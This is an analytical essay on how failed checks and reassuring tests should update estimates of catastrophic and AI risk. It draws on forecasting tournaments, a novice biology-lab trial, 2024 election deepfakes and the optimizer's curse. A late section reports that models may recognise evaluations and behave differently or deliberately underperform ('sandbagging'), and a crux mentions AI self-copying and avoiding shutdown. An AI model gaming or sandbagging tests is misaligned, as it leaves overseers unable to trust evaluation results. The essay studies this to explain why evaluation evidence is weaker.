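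Many of the questions were about events that didn't happen, which is partly why the simple formulas did so well. Forecasters' scores barely differ on such questions. If an event doesn't occur, someone who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and someone who gave it 3% gets 0.0009. For Olympiad gold, which was won, the difference in score between forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% is about 0.12, or roughly 150 times as large. Yet the questions about events that didn't happen most resemble a question about extinction, where the difference between 1% and 3% matters a great deal.

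The participants were also similar in skill, which would weaken any correlation between skill and belief. If the correlation is 0.5 in a large population, it shrinks to about 0.19 in a group whose skill varies only a third as much. Combining scores across topics could also hide a pattern. People who expect little change would have done well on questions about hydrogen and badly on questions about AI benchmarks, so their total scores might look average even if accuracy on AI questions was correlated with a particular view of AI risk.

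The result does count against the idea that the best forecasters are clearly less worried. If they had been, sceptics would have had good evidence against the high estimates, so anyone who would have accepted that evidence should now take the high estimates slightly more seriously.

### One disposition behind several estimates

In the original tournament, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Everyone was estimating the same quantities, so the differences between their estimates are also differences between their errors. Someone who errs higher than others on one risk will therefore usually do so on the other risks too.

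The argument from Ord's climate figure needed this kind of link, a habit that could affect every estimate in a table of risks. If a check showed that the high estimates of one risk were wrong, that would be some reason to lower the same people's estimates of other risks. If it showed that the low estimates were wrong, the forecasters who gave them would have to raise their other estimates. The correlation is not evidence that either group is right, and it cannot be used to detect an error that everybody made.

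People may worry about several dangers at once for reasons other than a general disposition to expect disaster. They may think, perhaps correctly, that governments handle emergencies badly, which is a reason to worry about many dangers. They may also have taken several estimates from the same community. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

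The format of the questions may matter too. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. Someone who found percentages below 1% unnatural would give high numbers for every risk. One of the institute's employees guessed that the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, because most experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

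### When people disagree only about the distant future

The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this fits the idea that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by a poor accuracy score. If so, the long-range forecasts deserve less trust than the short-range ones. However, the sceptics' low estimates for 2100 can't be scored soon either.

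The pattern can also come from consistent reasoning. Someone who believes that AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than people, and that such AI is at least a decade away, should make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100.

On either explanation, near-term results will rarely show which side is right. The people most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, such as measures of AI progress. When both sides give an event the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the outcome is not evidence for either view. This is another reason to expect a near-zero correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term risk estimates.

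As a substitute for scoring long-range forecasts, the institute tested how well participants could predict each other's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk, and Karger and colleagues found that strong AI-risk proponents overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. But people who already think like the group can predict its answers more easily, so this test may measure how typical a person's views are. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts about computers that might have experiences, found little connection between this skill and most beliefs. Only four of about 50 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. Better predictors tended to expect faster growth in digital minds, however.

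### How far would events before 2030 change people's minds?

In April and May 2023, the institute looked for near-term questions on which the two sides would disagree. It set up an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were domain experts worried about AI, and 11 were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

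The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of these changes had little to do with the discussions. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the political and public attention that AI risk began to receive after the release of GPT-4.

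Both groups searched for *cruxes*, questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and would change their long-term estimates as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the other group would be reassured if it didn't. For the median pair of opponents, the answer should on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

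Two illustrations in the report give an idea of how far a good crux could move a single person:

| | Worried participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the answer | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if no | 29.7% | 0.41% |

The sceptic's estimate would more than triple if the answer were yes, but it would still be lower than a worried participant's estimate if the answer were no.

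The two groups disagreed mainly about later events. They gave similar chances that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median of 90% among sceptics and 88% among worried participants. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

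The wrong forecasts about AI benchmarks therefore weaken only part of the case for a low risk estimate. They are a reason to expect very capable AI sooner, and so to doubt a date like 2450, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether such AI would want to kill everyone or could do it.

The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years and the worried group gave 40%, a small gap compared with the one between their estimates for 2100. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. The researchers left open how much to trust either group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts about AI in 2030 prove mostly right.

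### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

A much older set of forecasts provides some evidence about long-range accuracy itself. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored all of these forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

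On nuclear weapons, experts had an average Brier score of 0.034, clearly better than the 0.057 of other educated forecasters. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Expertise gave no advantage on borders even in the short run, and errors there grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons when forecasts looked further ahead.

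This suggests that short-range results can show which *subjects* people can forecast further ahead, although two subjects are a very small sample. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the study cannot show whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one.

The researchers also recalculated the scores under alternative histories. If Iran had become a nuclear power before 2022, the experts' advantage would have grown, but a nuclear war would have eliminated it. This is a serious problem for extending the result to human extinction, because a forecaster can build an excellent record during decades in which the rare disaster doesn't occur.

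Long-range estimates also require forecasters to work out how yearly risks combine, which one-year forecasts do not. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. People tend to underestimate how quickly risk adds up, so someone who judges next year's danger well may still give a poor estimate of the risk by 2100.

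### What the expert panel has found

The institute started a larger project in 2025, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers its first results, from 339 experts. The median forecast was a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In summer 2026, leading forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists this among the cases in which forecasters underestimated AI.

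Superforecasters, who underestimated AI more than experts did in the tournament, have since raised their forecasts of its importance about twice as much. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panel members forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters now expect AI to outperform most professionals at non-physical work slightly earlier than experts do. Their median forecast is 2047, compared with 2050 for experts.

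How much else superforecasters should reconsider depends on why their AI forecasts were wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes two explanations. One is that progress in different AI abilities is so closely linked that years of bad forecasts amount to a single miss, which even a good forecaster will sometimes make. The other is that superforecasters' usual method, starting from how often things happened in the past and adjusting slightly, works badly for AI. The second casts more doubt on their risk estimates, because many sceptics used a similar method to estimate risk when they assumed that the world usually changes slowly. It also looks more likely than it did, because the superforecasters' AI forecasts were too low in 2022 and again in 2026, after they had seen the earlier misses.

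The panel has also estimated how strongly long-term risk depends on near-term progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' median estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity:

| By | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

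"Rapid" progress means that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, while "slow" progress means that it is only a capable assistant. The estimates for 2100 under the two scenarios differ by 8 percentage points, which is the dependence in the product formula. Someone who accepts these figures and moves 30 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress should raise their estimate for 2100 by 0.3 × 8, or 2.4 points.

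For these experts, a failed forecast about AI progress is a reason to change a long-term risk estimate, even though the tournament found no link between people's general accuracy and their views on risk. The failure shows that the world may be on a more dangerous path, whoever made the forecast. A sceptic who thinks advanced AI would be harmless has no such reason, because that person's risk estimate barely depends on AI progress.

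More tournament questions will have answers in 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* explains that, before then, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the most accurate panel members and examine their beliefs about other subjects. A faster test might use AI systems, which now forecast short-range events about as well as the best humans. Researchers could remove all information about recent decades from a system, ask it to forecast events in that period, and score its long-range predictions immediately.

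## What do reassuring tests of today's AI say about later AI?

Soot behaves today as it did over Kuwait in 1991, so measurements from then still help predict the smoke from a future war. AI systems change quickly. A test may show that current models lack some dangerous ability, but within months people are using different models. The result is still true of the old models, while most serious warnings are about later ones.

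How far a reassuring test result applies to later AI depends on what caused it. The result remains reassuring as long as later models share that cause, but not once developers have removed it.

### A trial with 153 novices

AI companies and governments worry that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons. By 2025 the best models outscored most experts on written biology tests, but nobody knew how much they would help a beginner in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this question. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on a set of tasks. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual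 safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The graders did not know who was in which group.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks in the trial estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

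### What the trial could have detected

The *sensitivity* of a test is the probability that it will detect a danger when one is present. A smoke alarm with a flat battery stays silent whether or not the house is on fire, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no reason to feel safe. When a test with low sensitivity finds nothing, the result is almost as uninformative.

Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, roughly a tripling of the odds. A trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting that effect. But so few people in either group finished that the chance of detection fell to about 73% for a tripling of the odds and 36% for a doubling. The table shows how probable the result was in each case, assuming the usual 5% false positive rate.

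| True effect of AI on the odds of success | Chance of no significant difference | Chance that four of the nine successes had AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 25% |
| Doubled | 64% | 11% |
| Tripled | 27% | 4% |

Suppose someone thought AI was equally likely to have doubled the odds of success or to have had no effect. If they learned only that the difference was not significant, they should still give the doubling a 40% chance. The actual results, in which slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it, lower that to about 30%. If they had instead started with a 50% chance of a tripling, the same results would lower it to about 14%. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not help novices enormously, but only weak evidence that they did not help at all.

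### How forecasters reacted

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage.

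Sixty-five of them answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change makes sense, because AI contributes only part of that risk and anyone planning an attack in 2028 could use much newer models.

But the forecasters did not expect newer models to help novices much more. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was only 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Those forecasts make sense only if better models would not quickly remove the main obstacle.

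### Was the obstacle hands-on skill or bad advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes two ways people explained the result. Some thought it confirmed the importance of *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people acquire by doing something and can't easily get from text. Others thought the models weren't good enough yet. This is Duhem's problem again, and how long the result holds depends on which explanation is right.

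Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think tank RAND looked for the answer in the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, even about planning that required no practical skill. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with AI who had got the planning right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had tried an approach that could have worked. Since 12 of the 56 finished, the success rate among people with a workable plan was as high as 41%, not the 21% that had suggested a shortage of hands-on skill. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, also blames the models, recalling in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

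Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, which is a strong reason to treat part of the trial's result as out of date. These improvements don't show that novices would now succeed, because the 29 people with workable plans may also have been the most capable. Only a new trial can show whether better advice helps more people finish.

The reanalysis can change a reader's forecast for later models even though the trial's success rates stay the same. Suppose a reader gives a later model a 10% chance of helping novices greatly if hands-on skill was the main obstacle, and a 60% chance if bad advice was. If the two explanations seem equally likely, the overall chance is 35%. If the reanalysis raises the probability of the bad-advice explanation to 75%, the overall chance rises to 47.5%.

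In an essay for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, called it a snapshot of mid-2025. Four new leading models came out while it was running. Righetti wants researchers to run such trials about twice a year, since AI companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He also writes that companies used to help rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts on written biology tests, but can no longer do so because the models now do better than experts on most of them.

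### Anthropic's later judgement

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) placed the model above the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but below the higher one. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known kinds of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon.

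This does not directly contradict the trial, because the models are more than a year apart and Anthropic did not claim to have measured such help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the lower threshold, so Anthropic "conservatively" treats its models as having passed it and adds safeguards.

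Much of the evidence behind that decision came from automated tests and experts' ratings, and the trial had shown that good results on written tests may not translate into practical help. Anthropic shares some of this doubt and plans to retire one of its automated tests because it isn't convinced that a high score means much outside the test. The decision is a precaution and doesn't cancel the trial's result.

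### The elections of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. Many people expected *deepfakes* (realistic fake pictures, videos and recordings made with AI) to disrupt that year's elections.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked this fear in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which covers every case in a database that *WIRED* compiled from elections around the world. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that people could have made each of the 39 deceptive fakes without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. In the United States, crude fakes such as misleadingly edited videos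 were seven times as common as AI-generated ones.

Later reviews also found little damage. According to CTech, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute identified only 27 AI disinformation campaigns around the British, French and European Parliament elections, and these mostly reached small groups who already agreed with their message. The institute also found no measurable effect on the result of the American election.

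The reviews found "no measurable effect", which is strong evidence against the fear that deepfakes would overwhelm elections. But they could easily have missed a small effect, such as a shift of a tenth of a percentage point, which could decide an extremely close race. Deepfakes may also do harm without changing who wins. The researcher Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that they seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties and reinforcing false beliefs about candidates.

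As with the biology trial, how long the result will hold depends on its cause. Gizmodo attributed the fakes' small impact to their poor quality, which better tools would fix. Kapoor and Narayanan argue instead that misinformation succeeds mainly with people who already want to believe it and don't need a convincing fake. The popularity of crude edits supports their argument.

Their other argument, that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute, may not hold up as well. AI agents that can run a whole campaign might make distribution cheaper too. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards could plan and run simulated influence campaigns. Its score fell in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between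 strong models and its targets were simulated people. The test provides some evidence that AI has become better at running campaigns, but no evidence that those campaigns would change real votes.

### Which later claims do these results affect?

A warning about the misuse of AI usually depends on three premises: AI has a certain ability, attackers will use it, and their use of it will change what happens. The biology trial and the elections tested different premises.

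| Premise | Biology trial | Elections of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Present ability | Evidence against a very large benefit to novices | Little evidence, since crude fakes did the same job |
| Use by attackers | None, since the participants were volunteers | Less deceptive use than people had feared |
| Effect on outcomes | None | No measurable effect on results |

Whether future models will help novices make weapons depends on what those models can do, so the trial is evidence against that claim only to the extent that the same obstacles remain. The experience of 2024 is still evidence against the claim that AI propaganda will decide elections, since that claim depends on the propaganda's effect on voters, if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about why people believe misinformation.

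Someone who accuses AI researchers of crying wolf can fairly cite the election fears. Kapoor and Narayanan add that people had similar fears about the GPT-2 model in 2019, the American election of 2020 and Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. This poor record is a good reason to doubt the next warning that a new tool will greatly increase political lies. But Kapoor and Narayanan don't conclude that the dangers of AI are generally exaggerated. They describe non-consensual sexual images as a real danger, along with politicians' ability to dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. They have also criticised estimates of extinction risk, but mainly because the estimates lack a suitable reference class. Likewise, the Knight Institute's paper *Don't Panic Yet* warns that focusing on elections can distract people from other harms.

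Righetti concludes from the biology trial that the current biological risk from AI is lower than most experts had inferred from written tests. He thinks the trial is also informative about other threats, because models' scores in different subjects tend to rise together. Warnings about these threats may share the assumption that a model which does well on written tests will be equally useful in practice, and any warning that relies on this assumption deserves a little less confidence after the trial. But Righetti rejects treating the trial as a general verdict on safety. It studied novices repeating established work, and an expert who can recognise a model's mistakes may gain more from the same model.

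Warnings that AI systems might escape human control don't depend on how well novices do in a laboratory. Some do depend on AI being able to manipulate large numbers of people, and the elections are a weak reason to doubt that this would be easy.

### When models recognise a test

Tests can also become less sensitive as models improve. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubted in *GPT 5.5* that the company's tests would have caught new dangerous abilities or a new tendency to misbehave. He still thought the model was unlikely to pose big new risks, but he based this on his overall impression and on other people's experience of the model.

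A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently during the test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a model the institute tested before release often considered that it might be under evaluation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety when a model suspects a test, even though the model may behave the same way elsewhere.

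Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, and that a safe model would pass a certain test 99% of the time. If an unsafe model wouldn't recognise the test and would pass it 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to about 3%. If an unsafe model would recognise the test and therefore pass it 95% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 9.6%.

Models might also hide abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers this possible and is trying to make its tests more realistic. The company admits that it can't perfectly measure whether a model has noticed a test, and that models may notice more often than its researchers can detect.

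## How large should the change in confidence be, and in which direction?

Someone who decides that a failed check bears on an untested claim must still choose a new level of confidence in that claim. The product formula gives an exact answer only if they know how probable the claim would be with and without the shared assumption. Hardly anyone knows this when two claims share an author or a way of estimating, so it is easier to start from the size of the error the check found.

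### Bias and noise

Errors in estimates of small probabilities are easiest to measure in powers of ten. An estimate 10 times too high has an error of +1, one 100 times too high has an error of +2, and one 10 times too low has an error of −1. This scale suits estimates made by multiplying several uncertain figures. The pseudonymous blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the errors in such figures compound and that the results tend to vary over many powers of ten.

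Suppose each error has two parts. The *bias* is a lasting tendency of the author or method to go too high or too low, and the *noise* is different for every estimate. Before any check, a reader expects neither part to lean up or down, and gives each a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Each part alone then has about a two in three chance of being no worse than a factor of ten in either direction.

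Now a check finds that one estimate was 100 times too high, an error of +2. Bias and noise are equally good explanations, so the best guess is that each contributed +1. The likely bias is therefore a factor of 10. With several checks, the rule is

likely bias = average error × (number of checks × variance of bias) ÷ (number of checks × variance of bias + variance of noise)

If four estimates were on average 100 times too high, the likely bias is a factor of about 40. The base-10 logarithm of 100 is 2, 2 × 4 ÷ 5 is 1.6, and 10 to the power of 1.6 is about 40. The likely bias is below 100 because, even with four estimates, some of the error could be bad luck.

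Only part of the bias will affect a claim about another subject. An author may overestimate every danger, or only climate dangers. If the general part of the bias and the part specific to one subject have the same variance, half of the likely bias carries over. After one failed check, the bias carried over is +0.5, a factor of about 3, so an untested estimate of 10% becomes about 3%.

The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. In every row, half of the bias carries over.

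| What the reader knows | Likely bias | An untested 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate was 100 times too high | 10 times | 3.2% |
| One was 100 times too high, but noise has a variance of 4 | 2.5 times | 6.3% |
| One was 100 times too high, but the recalculation has noise of its own with a variance of 1 | 4.6 times | 4.6% |
| One was 100 times too high, and a critic chose it as the worst of ten | 2.3 times | 6.6% |
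| One was 100 times too high and three were right | 2.5 times | 6.3% |
| Four were on average 100 times too high | 40 times | 1.6% |
| Four were on average 100 times too high, but one person, who may be just as biased, did all the recalculations | 8 times | 3.6% |

Most realistic complications make the change in confidence smaller. A critic usually picks an estimate because it looks bad, and the recalculation usually relies on judgement too.

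The share of the bias that carries over to other claims matters as much as anything in the table. After one failed check, an untested estimate of 10% stays at 10% if none of the bias carries over and falls to 1% if all of it does. The best way to estimate that share is to check claims on different subjects, because four bad climate estimates may show only that the author estimates climate risks poorly. Under the same assumptions, four bad estimates on four different subjects would lower a 10% estimate on a fifth subject to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% if all four were about climate.

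These results are the middle of a wide range. After one failed check, the true figure could easily be ten times lower than 3%, or several times higher. The method also works badly for probabilities near 100%. Dividing 99.99% by 3.2 gives about 31%, but dividing the *odds* by 3.2 gives 99.97%. For an estimate of 10%, the two calculations give almost the same result (3.2% and 3.4%).

The calculation applies equally to errors in either direction. If the checked estimate had been 100 times too low, the untested estimate would rise from 10% to 32%, or to 26% if the adjustment multiplies the odds instead of the probability.

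### The optimizer's curse

Even an unbiased author will tend to overestimate whichever risk they rank highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst's estimates are right on average but have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 too high on average, because it is the one with the largest upward error.

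The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ. The average overestimate falls to 0.54 if those values are one unit apart, and to 0.07 if they are three units apart. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). A mistake in the original paper's simulation had understated the curse, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54.

Smith and Winkler propose starting from a prior about how good the options are likely to be and pulling each estimate towards it, more strongly when the estimate is noisy. Gelman, who independently published a similar treatment in 2007, stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the choice itself may be fine and that the mistake is to believe the estimate that came with it.

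In June 2026, titotal applied the idea to human extinction in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* The model is a simulation with four steps:

1. Draw the true probabilities of 100 threats from a *power law*, in which a threat at least ten times as dangerous is ten times as rare. The smallest is 1 in 10 million.
2. Multiply each by a random error that is as likely to be up as down, and that stays within a factor of 100 about 68% of the time.
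3. Rank the threats by the resulting estimates and pick the highest.
4. Repeat thousands of times and compare the top estimate with the truth.

The typical top threat looked like a 1 in 100 danger but was about 1 in a million, and the median overestimate was more than a factor of 50,000. With 10 threats instead of 100, the median overestimate was about a factor of 1,000. Reducing the typical error from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 made the overestimate about 100 times smaller.

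In a second version, estimates were typically off by a factor of 10 for 50 well-studied threats and by a factor of 100 for 50 speculative ones. Both kinds were equally dangerous on average. The top speculative threat usually looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, but it was actually about a quarter as dangerous. titotal points out that Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, a smaller gap than the factor of 175 that these errors alone produced.

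Readers criticized the model's inputs. One, dan.pandori, thought that the true dangers varied too little and the errors too much, and that these choices fully explained the result. The objection is a good one, because the true dangers have a standard deviation of only about 0.43 powers of ten, compared with 2 for the errors, so the ranking is almost entirely noise. In reply, titotal ran the model again with more variation in the dangers and less in the errors, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold.

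Other inputs that look just as reasonable give a much milder result. Suppose the true probabilities of ten threats have a standard deviation of two powers of ten, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of one power of ten. If both follow a bell curve on this logarithmic scale, the highest estimate will typically be too high by a factor of only about 5.

Nobody can check which inputs are right, as titotal admits. A power law describes the sizes of earthquakes and the death tolls of terrorist attacks quite well, but it may not describe how the chance of extinction varies across kinds of threat. In the model, only 1 threat in 10,000 has a true probability above 1 in 1,000, so a high estimate is almost certainly a mistake before anyone examines the reasons for it. Jim Buhler, another reader, asked where such a prior could come from. Someone who has studied many health charities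 knows roughly how effective a new one will be, but nobody has similar experience with threats to humanity.

Jack_S objected that the model doesn't include people learning from evidence. He also argued that many people had come to worry about AI independently, and that averaging independent estimates removes much of the noise. titotal replied that the main groups that study existential risk influenced each other, so an early overestimate could have spread to all of them. The size of the curse depends on how much of the agreement is independent, which is an open question.

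The curse needs a separate correction from the one for bias. A bias that multiplies every estimate by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't produce the curse. The bias calculation also relies on the assumption that noise was as likely to raise the untested estimate as to lower it, which isn't true for a threat that somebody singled out because it ranked highest. A failed check also matters here because a large error in *either* direction suggests that the estimates are noisy. Learning that someone had badly underestimated one risk would be a reason to trust the top of their list less.

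The reader MaxReith pointed out that a person who wants to work on the largest risk should still choose the one with the highest estimate if all the estimates are equally noisy. If they aren't, a well-studied risk with a lower estimate may be a better choice.

### What is left if the argument is wrong?

A failed check can also reduce trust in a particular argument. The new estimate then depends on what a person would believe without it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula. X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument about it is sound:

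P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a scientific report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, because the estimate can't fully account for errors in the report. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flawed argument adds one in a million to the risk. The total is about a thousand times the reported risk.

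Ord and colleagues argue that when a report's risk figure is already close to zero, a flaw is more likely to mean that the figure is too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher. They add that for extremely high estimates, doubt about the argument instead lowers the estimated risk.

The same loss of trust can therefore raise one estimate and lower another. In both rows of this table, a person who sets the argument aside would put the risk at 2%.

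| Risk if the argument is sound | Risk when trust in it is 0.6 | Risk when trust in it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (an alarming argument) | 31% | 16% |
| 0.01% (a reassuring argument) | 0.8% | 1.4% |

Halving trust in the alarming argument roughly halves the estimated risk, while halving trust in the reassuring one nearly doubles it. Both changes move the estimate towards the 2%. The formula also works better than the calculation with powers of ten when an argument implies near-certainty. If an argument implies a 99.99% chance of catastrophe, a 10% chance that it is unsound lowers the estimate to about 90%.

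The result depends heavily on the fallback figure, the chance of catastrophe if the report is flawed, which is also the hardest part to estimate. In the first example, this figure is assumed to be 1 in 1,000. If it were one in a million instead, the total would be only two in a billion, twice the reported figure. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to use. Their formula doesn't supply one, so anyone who uses it has to defend their own estimate.

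They also consider the objection that their reasoning would make even dropping a pencil seem too risky, since nobody can completely rule out that it will destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. Even if their own argument had a 90% chance of being wrong, the risk in the example would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

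### How often are arguments flawed?

Ord and colleagues roughly estimated P(not A) from how often journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical research, the rate was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

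*Probing the Improbable* takes 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable chance of a mistake in a single simple calculation, based on error rates like the following. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of the drugs they give, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

These rates measure different things, and none is exactly the rate used in the formula. Most of the errors in the journal sample came from rounding or copying, and few of those would overturn a conclusion. But the rates show that one in a billion is far too low an estimate of the chance of error in almost any argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses this point to challenge physicists' assurances about colliders. One physicist, Michelangelo Mangano, had spoken of probabilities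 below 10⁻⁴⁰.

Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State opened, physicists calculated the risk that it would create *strange matter*, a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. They estimated the risk at below 2 in a billion per year, but the calculation had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the calculation had about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error.

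After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that physicists had taken the Earth's survival of natural collisions as a sign of safety without allowing for an anthropic shadow (an effect that Thomas has since disputed). Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure. A flaw in a reassuring argument is a reason to move towards the fallback, but the repaired argument may be just as reassuring.

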